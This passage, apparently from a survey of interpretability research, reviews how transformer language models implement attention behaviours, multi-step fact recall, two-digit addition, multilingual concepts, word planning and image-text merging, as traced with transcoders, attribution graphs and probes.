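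Luger and colleagues also returned to a head that selects answers to multiple-choice questions. None of the passages that activated it most strongly contained a multiple-choice question. On other text, such as dialogue, it matched features for content the model had marked as relevant with features indicating that the model was about to produce that content. They think this is one general behaviour, but they can't yet describe it precisely enough to test.

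A fourth head attends to the item that doesn't belong. In 98% of 185 sentences of the form "… are all cities in [country]", its attention from the country was stronger to the one foreign city than to any other city. Its QK circuit reverses the sign of the similarity between a country and its own cities. Their average cosine similarity is 0.17 in the residual stream, but −0.47 between the head's queries for countries and its keys for their own cities.

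This was hard to see on ordinary text. In a passage about Zambia, the same head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a", where an earlier head had written Zambian features. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention weight from 0.87 to 0.08.

### Behaviours spread over several heads

Several attention heads may share one job, and each of them can do other jobs too. This is usually called attention superposition. In that case, a feature pair in any single head would show only part of the shared behaviour, mixed with whatever else that head does.

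Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention* (2025), looked for it with multitoken transcoders, which predict an attention layer's output through features that can use several heads. Each feature $f$ first reads the stream at every source position and gets an activation $z_f(h_j)$. The transcoder then moves that activation with a fixed mixture of the original heads' attention patterns, and the feature writes along one direction $d_f$:

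$$\hat y_i = \sum_f d_f \sum_{j\le i}\Big(\sum_r \lambda_{f,r}\,A^{(r)}_{ij}\Big)\, z_f(h_j).$$

If a feature weights two heads by 0.5 each, and the heads attend to a token with weights 0.8 and 0.4, the mixed weight is 0.6. An activation of 2 at that token therefore arrives as 1.2.

Jermyn and colleagues trained these transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. Many features were easy to interpret, including one that attends to tokens that break a pattern, such as an occasional 2 in a list of 1s. When they restricted each feature to a single head, the transcoder usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error, and more features linked seemingly unrelated tokens. They also trained a single SAE on the values of heads in layers 4 and 10, and it needed about half as many active features as two separate SAEs. This suggests that behaviours can be spread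 across layers as well as heads.

The researchers call these results preliminary. Mixtures of heads might also reconstruct a layer better even if the model doesn't use each mixture as a single unit. Multitoken transcoders take their attention patterns from the original model, so they don't explain why the heads attend where they do.

He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, trained replacement heads that compute their own attention patterns. They replaced the 12 heads in each layer of Pythia-160M with about 6,000, of which 64 are active per token. In Llama 3.1 8B, they replaced the 32 heads in each layer with about 32,000. Each new head writes along a single direction. About 25% of the new heads were spread across several original heads. One new head that continues repeated phrases containing "you" came almost equally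 from two original heads in layer 5.

However, both of those heads perform induction on their own, so a researcher could have understood them separately. Luger and colleagues want a stricter example: a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any one head and becomes clear only when several are viewed together. In May 2026 they knew of no confirmed case in a real language model. A head with several functions doesn't prove superposition either. Unlike a neuron, a head can write along many directions, so later layers can separate its functions without using the output of other heads.

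Even the right units might be too complex to interpret. When He and colleagues built replacement heads, they could limit each one to a single output direction, but performance dropped when its QK circuit had fewer dimensions than an original head's. Jermyn and colleagues tried to rebuild attention patterns from features that each match one query direction with one key direction. They couldn't do it accurately with a small number of active features, and about a thousand induction features contributed nearly all of the reconstruction. Limiting the output to one direction may also have split a single copying behaviour into fragments, since the replacement heads in Pythia include separate ones for repeating "you", "ve" and last names.

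## How do models combine facts and numbers across layers?

A single fact can reach the output by more than one path. Ameisen and colleagues gave their 18-layer model the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", and it predicted "basketball" with 65% probability. In the attribution graph, one path starts at "plays" and "sport" and activates features that promote sports in general, including basketball and football. The other starts at Jordan's name and activates features for discussions of basketball, which raise the logit of "basketball" and lower that of "football". Some features on both paths also connect directly to the output through attention heads.

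The two paths don't have to meet in a further feature. Softmax exponentiates the logits, so adding two contributions to a word's logit multiplies that word's weight in the prediction. A word that both paths promote therefore ends up far ahead of words that only one promotes, as in this made-up example with three candidates:

| Word | From "sport" | From "Jordan" | Probability | Without "Jordan" | Without "sport" |
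|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| basketball | 3 | 3 | 94% | 49% | 50% |
| football | 3 | −1 | 2% | 49% | 1% |
| NBA | 0 | 3 | 5% | 2% | 50% |

When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed either the "sport" or the "Michael Jordan" features, the logit of "basketball" changed a lot but the other group of features changed much less, as expected if the two groups affect the logit through parallel paths. Suppressing the features for discussions of basketball also changed the logit a lot.

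The start of the Jordan path is less clear. Its supernode mixes features for "Michael", a layer 1 feature for the full name, and features for other celebrities. The graph therefore shows more clearly how the model uses the fact than how it retrieves it.

### From Dallas to Austin

In the graph for "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and "capital" features activate "say a capital" features. These two paths do meet, because "Texas" and "say a capital" both feed "say Austin". The shortcut goes directly from "Dallas" to "Austin", alongside this route. It could work like the Jordan circuit, with "Dallas" promoting Texan place names, "capital" promoting capitals, and Austin being promoted by both.

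Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph by suppressing one group at a time in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but not "Texas". When they suppressed "say a capital", the model continued with something other than a capital.

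Replacing "Texas" with "California" changed the answer to "Sacramento", which shows that the answer can depend on the intermediate state. When the researchers swapped in other places, those that weren't US states needed a stronger intervention, perhaps because their features fit less naturally into this circuit.

What a swap can prove depends on how strongly the new features are activated. Suppose the two-step route adds 4 to the logit of "Austin" and the shortcut adds 1. Swapping in "California" at normal strength then gives "Sacramento" 4 and "Austin" 1. If the shortcut adds 5 instead, "Austin" stays ahead by 5 to 4, but doubling the "California" features puts "Sacramento" ahead by 8 to 5. A swap that works only at high strength shows that the two-step route exists, but not that it normally decides the answer.

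Other models and methods give similar results. In a joint post with other research groups, Lindsey and colleagues report both the Texas step and the shortcut in Gemma 2 2B, on the reworded prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in". Arora and colleagues traced the task in Llama 3.1 8B without transcoders. They found small sets of neurons for individual steps, such as mapping a city to its state, and steering those neurons changed the model's output. The intermediate step of identifying the state is therefore unlikely to be an artifact of transcoders.

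The features behind these steps are often less tidy than the labels suggest. Patel and colleagues generated automatic descriptions of features from Gemma's graph for the Dallas prompt and found that one feature on the word "capital" responds to capital in the financial sense. Another promotes "governor" after the names of states. A third fires on words such as "in" and "to" before a location and promotes the names of capitals.

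### When the intermediate answer appears

A graph of one prompt can't show how often models take two steps, or why they fail. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) studied this with 82,020 queries based on Wikidata, a public database of facts. One query is "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". To answer "Yoko Ono" in two steps, a model has to identify the "bridge entity", John Lennon, whom the query doesn't mention.

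For each of six models, the researchers dropped queries that the model could still answer without "Imagine" or "the performer of". They then compared queries the model answered correctly with queries it got wrong even though it could recall each fact separately. Each group had 172 to 656 queries per model.

To find the bridge entity, they used Patchscopes, which copies the stream vector from one token and layer into a second prompt, in place of an "x" at the end of a list of short descriptions such as "Leonardo DiCaprio is an American actor". If the model then describes John Lennon, the vector contained information about him. The table gives the average layer at which this method first decoded the bridge entity at the end of "Imagine" and the answer at the last token.

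| Model | Layers | Bridge, correct queries | Bridge, failed queries | Answer, correct queries | Answer, failed queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 16.2 | 17.5 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 16.9 | 16.9 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 13.5 | 17.2 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.2 | 30.7 | 35.9 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 14.1 | 13.6 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 13.5 | 17.2 |

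In every model, the bridge entity appeared before the answer on average, counting only the queries where decoding succeeded (41 to 78% for the bridge entity). Biran and colleagues also blocked the last token from attending to the end of "Imagine", seven layers at a time, to see where this changed the output. Combining this test with two ways of decoding the bridge entity at the last token, they detected information passing from the end of "Imagine" to the last token in 71 to 97% of cases, mostly in the middle layers.

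They suspect that models often fail because the first step finishes too late. A token's vector passes through each layer only once. Suppose only layers 5 to 15 can turn "Lennon" into "Ono". The model can still complete the second step if "Lennon" reaches the last token at layer 12, but not if it arrives at layer 18.

To test this, they copied a vector from a later layer back to an earlier layer at the same token and let the model continue from there. This method, called back-patching, gives the model another pass through the layers in between. It produced the right answer for 32 to 66% of the failed queries, depending on the model and the token.

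That result is good evidence that many failed runs contain usable information, but it probably overstates how many fail because the bridge entity appears too late. A query counted as rescued if any pair of an earlier and a later layer worked, and a 32-layer model has 496 such pairs. The table also gives only mixed support for the lateness explanation. The bridge entity appeared more than one layer later in failed queries in three of the six models, and slightly earlier in two.

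*Back Attention* (2025) partly supports the explanation that queries fail because information arrives too late, but it adds a second cause. In failed queries, the last token picks up information about the bridge entity only at layer 28, which leaves layers 28 to 31 to turn it into the answer. The same information also raises the probability of the bridge entity, so the model may give "John Lennon" as the answer.

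Another explanation is that the first lookup may produce its result in a form the second lookup can't use. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) considers models that learn "Russ's spouse is Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing" as separate facts. Training on the first fact shapes the representation of "Hay" to produce the word as output, but the second lookup needs a representation that works as input. This is speculation, but it implies a different remedy, because more layers would help with a late first step but not with a representation in the wrong form.

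### Do the steps happen in order?

More recent work on two-step questions mostly supports the order that Biran and colleagues found. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) applies the unembedding to intermediate layers. In the model it examines, the bridge entity is highly probable by layer 5 at the words for the first relation. After layer 5, the probability of the final answer starts to rise at the words for the second relation.

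Longer chains fit this pattern less well. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used Patchscopes on questions with up to four steps. The table gives the average first layer at which they could decode the first bridge entity at the question's subject and the final answer at the last token. It includes only questions where the model answered both the whole question and every part correctly.

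| Steps | Llama 3 8B, first bridge | Llama 3 8B, final answer | GPT-J, first bridge | GPT-J, final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 4.4 | 8.4 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 3.6 | 5.1 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 | 5.4 | 9.5 |

On four-step questions, the final answer in Llama became readable before the first bridge entity, and filtering out noisy readings did not change this order. In GPT-J, an older open model with 6 billion parameters, the first bridge entity still became readable first on average, although only 42 four-step questions qualified.

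Liu and colleagues propose that the words of the question trigger likely answers at the last token before the model works through the steps, and that attention in later layers then chooses among them. To test whether these early candidates matter, they added noise to the subject's embedding and copied single activations from that run into a normal one. In GPT-J, disrupting the early layers at the last few tokens lowered the probability of the right answer more than disrupting the subject did, especially on longer questions. In Llama, the subject mattered much more.

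In failed questions, the later entities were hard to decode in early layers, and the final answer often did not overtake the bridge entities in late layers. On this account, a late first step is not the main cause of failure.

The studies may disagree partly because they chose their questions differently. Biran and colleagues removed questions that a model could answer from only part of the text, whereas Liu and colleagues sorted theirs by whether the model answered correctly. Some of the early answers may therefore be good guesses based on the last words of the question. Decoding an answer early also doesn't mean that the model has finished computing it.

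Shortcuts make it hard to measure how well a model combines facts, because the model may have learned to link a question's starting entity directly to its answer. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues use questions such as which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. They exclude questions whose starting entity and answer might have appeared together in the training data.

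Newer models can answer some questions with longer chains of steps without writing the steps out. Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, tested models on questions that combined facts they could already recall, such as which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death. Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-step and 34% of three-step questions correctly. Claude Opus 4 answered 31% and 7% correctly, and did better than the newer Opus 4.5. These scores don't show whether the models computed the steps in order.

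### Adding 36 and 59

Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "calc: 36+59=" and looked at the features active on the "=" token. They plotted each feature's activity for all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. On these plots, a feature for a sum produces a diagonal stripe, and a feature for last digits produces a grid.

The graph shows the addition split into parallel paths. One computes the last digit, while others estimate the sum at different levels of precision. The table shows the last-digit path and the least precise estimation path.

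| Stage | Last digit | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| Input numbers | "ends in 6", "ends in 9" | "about 30", "about 59" |
| One number to add | "add something ending in 9" | "add something near 57" |
| Lookup | "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" | "near 36 plus near 60" |
| Sum | "ends in 5" | "near 92" |

Lookup features combine a property of each number, much as a person remembers that 6 plus 9 ends in 5. They provide the intermediate step that the parallelogram constraint requires.

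The paths meet in features for sums ending in 95, and the model outputs "95". The estimate doesn't have to be exact. If it is "near 92" with an error of less than 5, the sum lies between 88 and 96, and 95 is the only number in that range that ends in 5.

Ameisen and colleagues tested the paths by reversing groups of features. Reversing the last-digit feature of either number suppressed the rest of the last-digit path but left the size estimate mostly intact. Reversing the approximate-size features suppressed the low-precision path but did not affect the last digit. This is good evidence that the model processes the two kinds of information separately.

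The actual answers are harder to explain. With the "6" feature reversed, the model answered 98 with high confidence. The first digit was still right, and the last digit was what 9 plus 9 would give, as if a second 9 had replaced the 6. Reversing the "9" feature should then give 92, because 6 plus 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. Because reversing a feature is different from removing it, the resulting digit may not correspond to any actual addition.

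Reversing the "6 plus 9" lookup features made the model spread its prediction over a range of about 5, and reversing the "ends in 95" feature produced a wider range. In both cases, the model could still estimate the sum but had lost the information needed to identify the exact number.

### The same features outside arithmetic

Lindsey and colleagues found that the "6 plus 9" lookup feature also fires on text with no written sum. One example is a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1995 (1959 + 36). The graph for this citation contains features from the simple addition problem, along with features for the journal's founding year.

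To test the connection, they replaced the "6 plus 9" feature with one for "9 plus 9", and the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. Suppressing the original feature had only a weak direct effect on the output, but it changed the prediction indirectly, through the features for sums, as expected if the lookup is an intermediate step. It is still unexplained how the model recognises that a citation calls for addition and which numbers to add.

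A sum can also be an intermediate result. The model correctly completes "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27. The "4 + 5" features push it towards outputting "9", but they also feed later features that use the 9 in the multiplication. Features for the type of expression help determine whether the model outputs the 9 or multiplies it.

None of this appears in the model's own explanation. When Lindsey and colleagues asked how it had added 36 and 59, its reply described adding the last digits, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. But the graph for its answer "95" in that conversation contained the same kinds of input, lookup and sum features as the graph for the shorter prompt.

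### Heuristics, lookups or circles?

According to Ameisen and colleagues, Nikankin and colleagues had already studied individual neurons and described addition as a "bag of heuristics", a combination of imprecise rules. Some neurons respond to one of the numbers and others to the result, at various levels of precision and for various remainders. The transcoder graph is largely consistent with this account and also shows the lookup step between the numbers and the result.

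The Fourier account starts from the way a model represents numbers. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) models the residual stream for a number $a$ as a fixed matrix times a vector of simple functions,

$$h_a = C\,\Big[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \ldots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_k},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_k}\Big]^\top,$$

with periods $T$ of 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each cosine and sine pair places the number on a circle, and the first entry grows with the number, so together they trace a helix. An earlier paper, *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024), also explains addition with Fourier features.

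On a circle, adding two numbers means adding their angles. The angles for 36 and 59 are:

| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Combined angle | What it gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The sum is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | The sum is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | The sum ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | The last two digits are 95 |

In principle, the circle with period 100 gives the whole answer by itself, but small errors matter more there than on the circle with period 10. An error of 10 degrees shifts the result by almost 3 on the period-100 circle and by only about 0.3 on the period-10 circle. The period-100 circle therefore works well for an approximate size and the period-10 circle for an exact last digit, the same split as in the traced graph. The evidence for the period-100 circle is less direct, since the researchers chose that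 period partly because people write numbers in base 10.

The Fourier account better explains why one representation can serve all two-digit numbers, because its formula needs only nine functions, while a lookup must cover 100 ordered pairs of last digits. But particular predictions, such as the change from 1995 to 1998, are easier to explain with the lookup account.

The accounts may also describe different parts of the same computation. Adding the vectors for 36 and 59 on the circle with period 10 doesn't add their angles. It gives a vector at 270 degrees, halfway between the two. The combined angle requires products, as in

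$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta,$$

so the model needs a nonlinear step that takes both numbers into account. Lookup features could be pieces of that step, each covering a small set of number pairs.

They could also be a product of the tracing method. In the joint post, Lindsey and colleagues warn that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structure, because training rewards them for preserving information but not its shape. A transcoder could break a circle into ten separate digit features and still predict the MLP's output well. An attribution graph also covers only one prompt, so it can show how the model adds 57 and 39 without showing a rule for adding any two numbers.

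## How do general concepts and plans form across layers?

The graph for the Dallas prompt goes from features for the word "Dallas" to features for Texas, then to features that promote "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues found a similar order in most of the prompts they traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Early features respond to particular words or other simple properties of the text, middle features represent more abstract concepts, and late features are easiest to describe by the words they promote.

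Tokenization helps explain this order. Early layers have to join the pieces of a split word, such as the French "contraire" (opposite), before the model can use its meaning. Late layers have to turn a concept back into a token.

Lindsey and colleagues offer the order as a broad observation and give no count. Their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from these successes. Studies of multilingual text provide firmer evidence because they measure how features change from layer to layer.

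Some paths skip the middle layers. In arithmetic prompts, for example, first-layer features for the "=" sign sometimes promote simple numbers directly at the output. Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) make these direct paths more prominent. Late layers also contain features that suppress the likely answer. One fires just before "Austin" but lowers that word's logit, perhaps to regulate the model's confidence.

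### Building a general feature from specific ones

Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that respond to many kinds of harmful requests. Lindsey and colleagues followed one such feature's strongest average connections backward and found features for particular harms, such as backdoors in hacked software. Following the connections forward, they found features for refusing.

A made-up unit shows how such a feature could combine its inputs:

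$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\text{explosives} + \text{hacking} + 2\,\text{request} - 2.5).$$

If each input is 1 when present, a request about explosives or hacking gives 0.5. A news article about either gives zero, as does a harmless request. The unit acts as an OR over the kinds of harm and as an AND between harm and request.

The specific features fire mostly on ordinary text like that used in pretraining, while the general ones fire mostly in user-assistant conversations. Transcoders trained only on pretraining text had very few refusal features. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learns separate categories of harm in pretraining and that fine-tuning then connects them to a general feature. The transcoder result is weak evidence for this, because a transcoder trained on few refusals may miss refusal features that the model has. Tracing the same model before and after fine-tuning would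 be a better test.

A model can also form a concept that the text never names. In one prompt, a woman who is 30 weeks pregnant has abdominal pain, a headache, high blood pressure and mildly raised liver enzymes, and the model has to suggest one more symptom to ask about. It answers "visual disturbances", which are a sign of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. In the graph, features for the patient's condition activate preeclampsia features, with pregnancy contributing most and blood pressure second. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits a gallbladder or bile duct disorder.

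Other general features are active unless something suppresses them. When a user asks Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays, features that fire in any conversation with the assistant activate "can't answer" features. For a famous name such as Michael Jordan, "known answer" features suppress the "can't answer" features. Activating the "known answer" features on the Batkin question made the model name a seemingly random sport, but activating "unknown name" features on the Jordan question did not produce a refusal. These interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activations, so the circuit is probably incomplete.

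### What a probe's direction is made of

A graph traced back from the next word can miss a concept that the model represents but does not express. If a harassment report quotes an insult, the model may predict a neutral word such as "removed", and the graph then shows what led to that word, not how the model detected the insult. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, trace back from a linear probe instead. The probe's score is the dot product of the residual stream with a learned direction $\theta$, so a feature's contribution to the score is calculated like its contribution to a later feature's input, with $\theta$ in place of the encoder vector. With $\theta = (0.6, 0.8)$, an "insult" feature with activation 3 and direction (1, 0) adds 1.8, and a "neutral report" feature with activation 1 and direction (0, −1) adds −0.8, for a total of 1.0.

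Palit and colleagues trained probes for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, and traced them with cross-layer transcoders (CLTs). In Gemma, the toxicity score rises most steeply at layer 22, but two features in the first layer carry most of the signal. One responds to insults about people's intelligence or sanity and the other to strong expletives and slurs, so the toxicity direction depends heavily on particular words.

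The other probes also rely on surface cues:

- The most informative sentiment feature was active on 87 of 100 prompts and fired almost equally on positive and negative ones, so it probably detects the kind of text.
- The reasoning probe was trained to separate questions that need several facts from questions that need one. One of its features appeared in the graphs of 71 multi-fact questions and no single-fact ones, but it fires on comparisons such as "formal or casual".
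- One of the main truthfulness features responds to names of places, which is useful for a dataset with false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin".

An accurate probe may thus have learned patterns specific to its dataset along with the concept. We can detect this from the probe's graph, but not from its accuracy alone.

Palit and colleagues also removed features from the model to test whether recognising a concept and choosing the next token rely on different features. The table gives their results for two concepts in Gemma.

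| Features removed | Toxicity score | Next token changed | Truthfulness score | Next token changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | – | 41.9 | – |
| Only in the probe's graph | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Only in the next token's graph | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| In both graphs | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

The separation is clear for toxicity, but truthfulness depends much more on features that also help choose the next token. In Llama, removing the features found only in the truthfulness probe's graph hardly changed the probe's score.

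To see when a concept's circuit settles, the researchers compared graphs for probes at neighbouring layers, using one representative prompt per concept. The overlap was low in early layers and reached about 0.9 between layers 8 and 12. Some of this increase is expected, because both graphs draw on nearly the same earlier layers once the probes are deep in the model.

### Concepts shared between languages

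Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The graphs for the three prompts have a similar structure. Early features at the word "small" represent small size. At the last token, middle-layer features for antonyms help turn "small" into "large", mainly by changing where attention heads attend. Kamath and colleagues later examined this step on the French prompt. Other early features track the language and help late features produce the right word in that language.

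The researchers then edited each part separately. Replacing the antonym features with synonym features made the model give a synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt. Replacing the size features with features for heat made the model give the opposite of "hot". In both cases the new features came from an English prompt but worked in all three languages. Replacing the early language features changed the language of the answer but left the rest of the computation intact.

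These results are good evidence for shared concepts, although the synonym edit worked only at about four times the features' normal activation. The circuits also differ in their details, since only 10 of the 27 features in the multilingual groups appeared in all three pruned graphs, although 20 were active on all three prompts.

Lindsey and colleagues looked beyond single prompts by comparing the features active on paragraphs and their translations. For each layer, they divided the number of features active on both versions by the number active on either. If a paragraph activates 100 features, its translation activates 80, and 60 features are active on both, the overlap is 60/120 = 0.5. The overlap was highest in the middle layers and low near the first and last layers. It was higher in Haiku than in a smaller model, especially for pairs of languages with different scripts, such as English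 and Chinese.

Lindsey and colleagues describe English as the default output of Haiku's otherwise multilingual representation. The shared "say large" features often promote the English words "large" and "big" more directly than their equivalents in other languages. Those equivalents depend more on late features for a word in a particular language.

The shared middle might exist only because most training text is in English. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, tested this by training small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up between 20% and 90% of the text. They trained CLTs on these models and scored each feature by how evenly it fires across the languages:

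$$H = -\frac{1}{\log 5}\sum_{l=1}^{5} p_l \log p_l,$$

where $p_l$ is the share of the feature's active passages that are in language $l$. A feature that fires only on French scores 0, one split equally between French and English scores 0.43, and one spread equally over all five languages scores 1.

In the 12-layer models, the average score was low in early layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the output, regardless of how much of the training data was English. Sharing in the middle layers doesn't require English, since a model trained only on equal amounts of the other four languages showed the same pattern, with a peak at layers 5 and 6.

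The pattern also appeared in Llama 3.2 1B, but not in 4-layer models, where all layers had similar scores. Harrasse and colleagues take this as a sign that the pattern appears only above a certain model size. But the 4-layer models were trained on simple translated stories and the 12-layer models on web text, so size was not the only difference.

The division between layers is not strict. When the tokenizer kept words whole, layer 0 sometimes already linked words with the same meaning in different languages. Arabic words were often split into small fragments, and the first layers, up to layer 3, reassembled them. Circuits for function words such as articles remained mostly specific to one language.

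A few late features fire on 50 to 100% of the tokens in one language. When Harrasse and colleagues switched these off and added the matching features from another language, the word in the new language moved much higher in the model's ranking. Making it the top prediction usually required changing further features or trying several strengths. In the traced links, late language features receive information about the language from early features and from the tokens themselves. This fits both the shift in these models after an edit to late features and the change in Haiku's language after an edit to early ones.

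The late layers may also explain why models perform worse in some languages even though the languages share the middle layers. When the researchers trained a model further on Arabic, Chinese or German, the features that changed most were in late layers.

### Planning a word in advance

Late features promote the next word, but a model can also represent a word it will write several tokens later. Haiku does this at the line break of a couplet whose first line is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Features for the line's final sound activate features for both "rabbit" and "habit", and Haiku then writes "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

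These features also affect the words before the rhyme. In the graph for the word "like", the "rabbit" features promote features for comparisons, which help lead up to "a starving rabbit". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "rabbit", the model chose a different transition that suited "habit". They also activated features for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended with the chosen word in 70% of cases.

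Features for planned words appeared in only about half of the poems examined. The model may plan only some of the time, or the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) may lack features for some of the planned words.

Hanna and Ameisen propose a stricter definition of planning. A model plans forward if its representation of a later word causes it to write that word. It plans backward if the same representation also causes it to write words that prepare for the later one. They tested for planning in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, using three tasks in which the correct next word depends on the word after it.

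| Task | What the prompt contains | Correct next word, and why |
|---|---|---|
| a/an | The start of a sentence about a person who keeps financial records | "an", because "accountant" follows |
| is/are | Four of five dogs leave, and the next sentence begins "Now there" | "is", because the number 1 follows |
| el/la (Spanish for "the") | The start of a Spanish sentence about the sea animal with eight tentacles | "el", because the masculine noun "pulpo" (octopus) follows |

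All five models usually wrote "a" where it was correct, but "a" is the more common answer, so the cases that call for "an" are a better test. The two smallest models never wrote "an", the middle two did better, and only the 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% of these cases right. On the is/are task, models below 14 billion parameters could work out the number but still wrote phrases such as "there are 1 dog", so a lack of knowledge doesn't fully explain the smaller models' failures.

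In the largest model's graph for the first prompt, "accountant" features activate features that promote "an". Hanna and Ameisen set planning features like these to zero where a model had correctly written "an" and multiplied them by five where it had failed to. Zeroing them made "an" less likely and boosting them made it much more likely, while the probability of "a" hardly changed. Boosting random features did not help. The interventions also worked in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, so these models have a rudimentary form of the mechanism. When they fail to write "an", far fewer planning features are active than when they succeed.

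Much of the effect of the "accountant" planning features on "an" passes through the features that promote "an". When the researchers changed the planning features but froze all other features, leaving only the direct effect on the logit of "an", the intervention became much weaker. The model might instead treat "an accountant" as a single long word, but the researchers consider this much less plausible for "is 1 dog left", where they found similar planning. The Spanish task was less successful, and the planned-word features there responded to the word in English, which has no grammatical gender.

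Rhyming couplets require planning over a longer distance. The largest Qwen model rhymed correctly about 60% of the time, but its circuit acts mostly near the end of the second line. There, features that signal the approaching line end cause attention heads to attend to the end of the first line and copy its rhyme sound.

To test for forward planning, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and activated those for another sound. The larger models then used the new rhyme in up to about 40% of cases, which is evidence of forward planning. To test for backward planning, they removed the last word from the second lines written under this intervention and from the original second lines, then had the model finish both while steering it towards the new rhyme. The model produced the new rhyme about equally often in both cases, so the changed lines did not lead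 up to it any better than the originals.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the results from Haiku, which may be more capable. The interventions also differed. The Haiku experiments activated features for a particular word, while the Qwen experiments activated features for a sound that many words share, and a model can't write a line that leads up to a word it hasn't selected.

In another test on Qwen models, the researchers activated features for particular words while the models continued simple stories. The larger models sometimes wrote a whole fitting phrase, such as "in the night" for "night". Such features appeared in only a small minority of the couplet circuits, and the effect depended on steering strength.

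### Where images and text merge

A vision-language model also has to connect words with pictures. In Gemma 3 4B, a separate image encoder turns a picture into 256 vectors, which enter a 34-layer transformer along with the text tokens. Yang, Xiong and colleagues traced this transformer with per-layer transcoders in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (2026). They found that features responding to both a thing's appearance and its meaning appear only from around layer 20. Earlier features are mostly specific to either images or text. Some late-layer features still group things by appearance, responding to sea otters, seals and beavers alike.

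The model seems to do some work on the image before combining it with the text. Given a picture of "1+2", it activates middle-layer features for the appearance of the numeral 3. A picture of Mars activates features for space shuttles, although neither the picture nor the text contains one. When the model was given a picture of Mars with the text "This is the planet", replacing the visual features for Mars with those for Earth changed later features and the answer to match Earth.

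These interventions used transcoders in place of the MLPs, so the results show what the replacement model does and are weaker evidence about the original. The layer 20 figure comes from hand-labelled features in one model. Image features are especially hard to label because the image encoder's attention maps sometimes miss the relevant part of the picture.

Image generators such as FLUX.1 [schnell] run the same network several times, so features can form across steps as well as layers. FLUX.1 [schnell] starts from random noise and removes it in four steps. In the first 19 of its 57 blocks, text and image have separate MLPs and exchange information only through attention. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) trained transcoders for 16 of these blocks and traced 20 image features at each step.

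At the first step, 89.9% of the total edge strength in the graphs came from the text side. By the fourth, this had fallen to 5.4%, and the share of edges linking the two sides had fallen from 14.9% to 2.0%. The prompt therefore has most of its influence early, when the image is still mostly noise. An intervention confirmed this, since suppressing the text features for "cat" during the first two steps removed the cat from 72.2% of images, while suppressing them during the last two never removed it. A related model, FLUX.1 [dev], showed nearly the same shift, but in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium the text side still supplied 36.1% at the last measured step.

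The graphs also show image features being built from several text features. The feature for red areas of an image takes input from text features for colours and for objects that are usually red. On the prompt "a white stop sign", "stop sign" promotes red more strongly than "white" suppresses it, and the model often draws a red sign.

Mazur and colleagues tried to correct such errors on eight prompts with 30 images each. Without intervention, 36.2% of the images had the requested colour. Suppressing the red image feature alone raised this to 56.2%, and suppressing three text features from that feature's graph as well raised it to 82.1%. Choosing the three text features by how often they fire with the red feature did almost as well, at 76.7%, but destroyed the object more often (21.7% against 13.8%).

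For image features, the traced features account for only 46% of the target's input, and errors for another 30%. The graphs also stop before the last 38 blocks, where text and image share weights, so any merging there is untraced.

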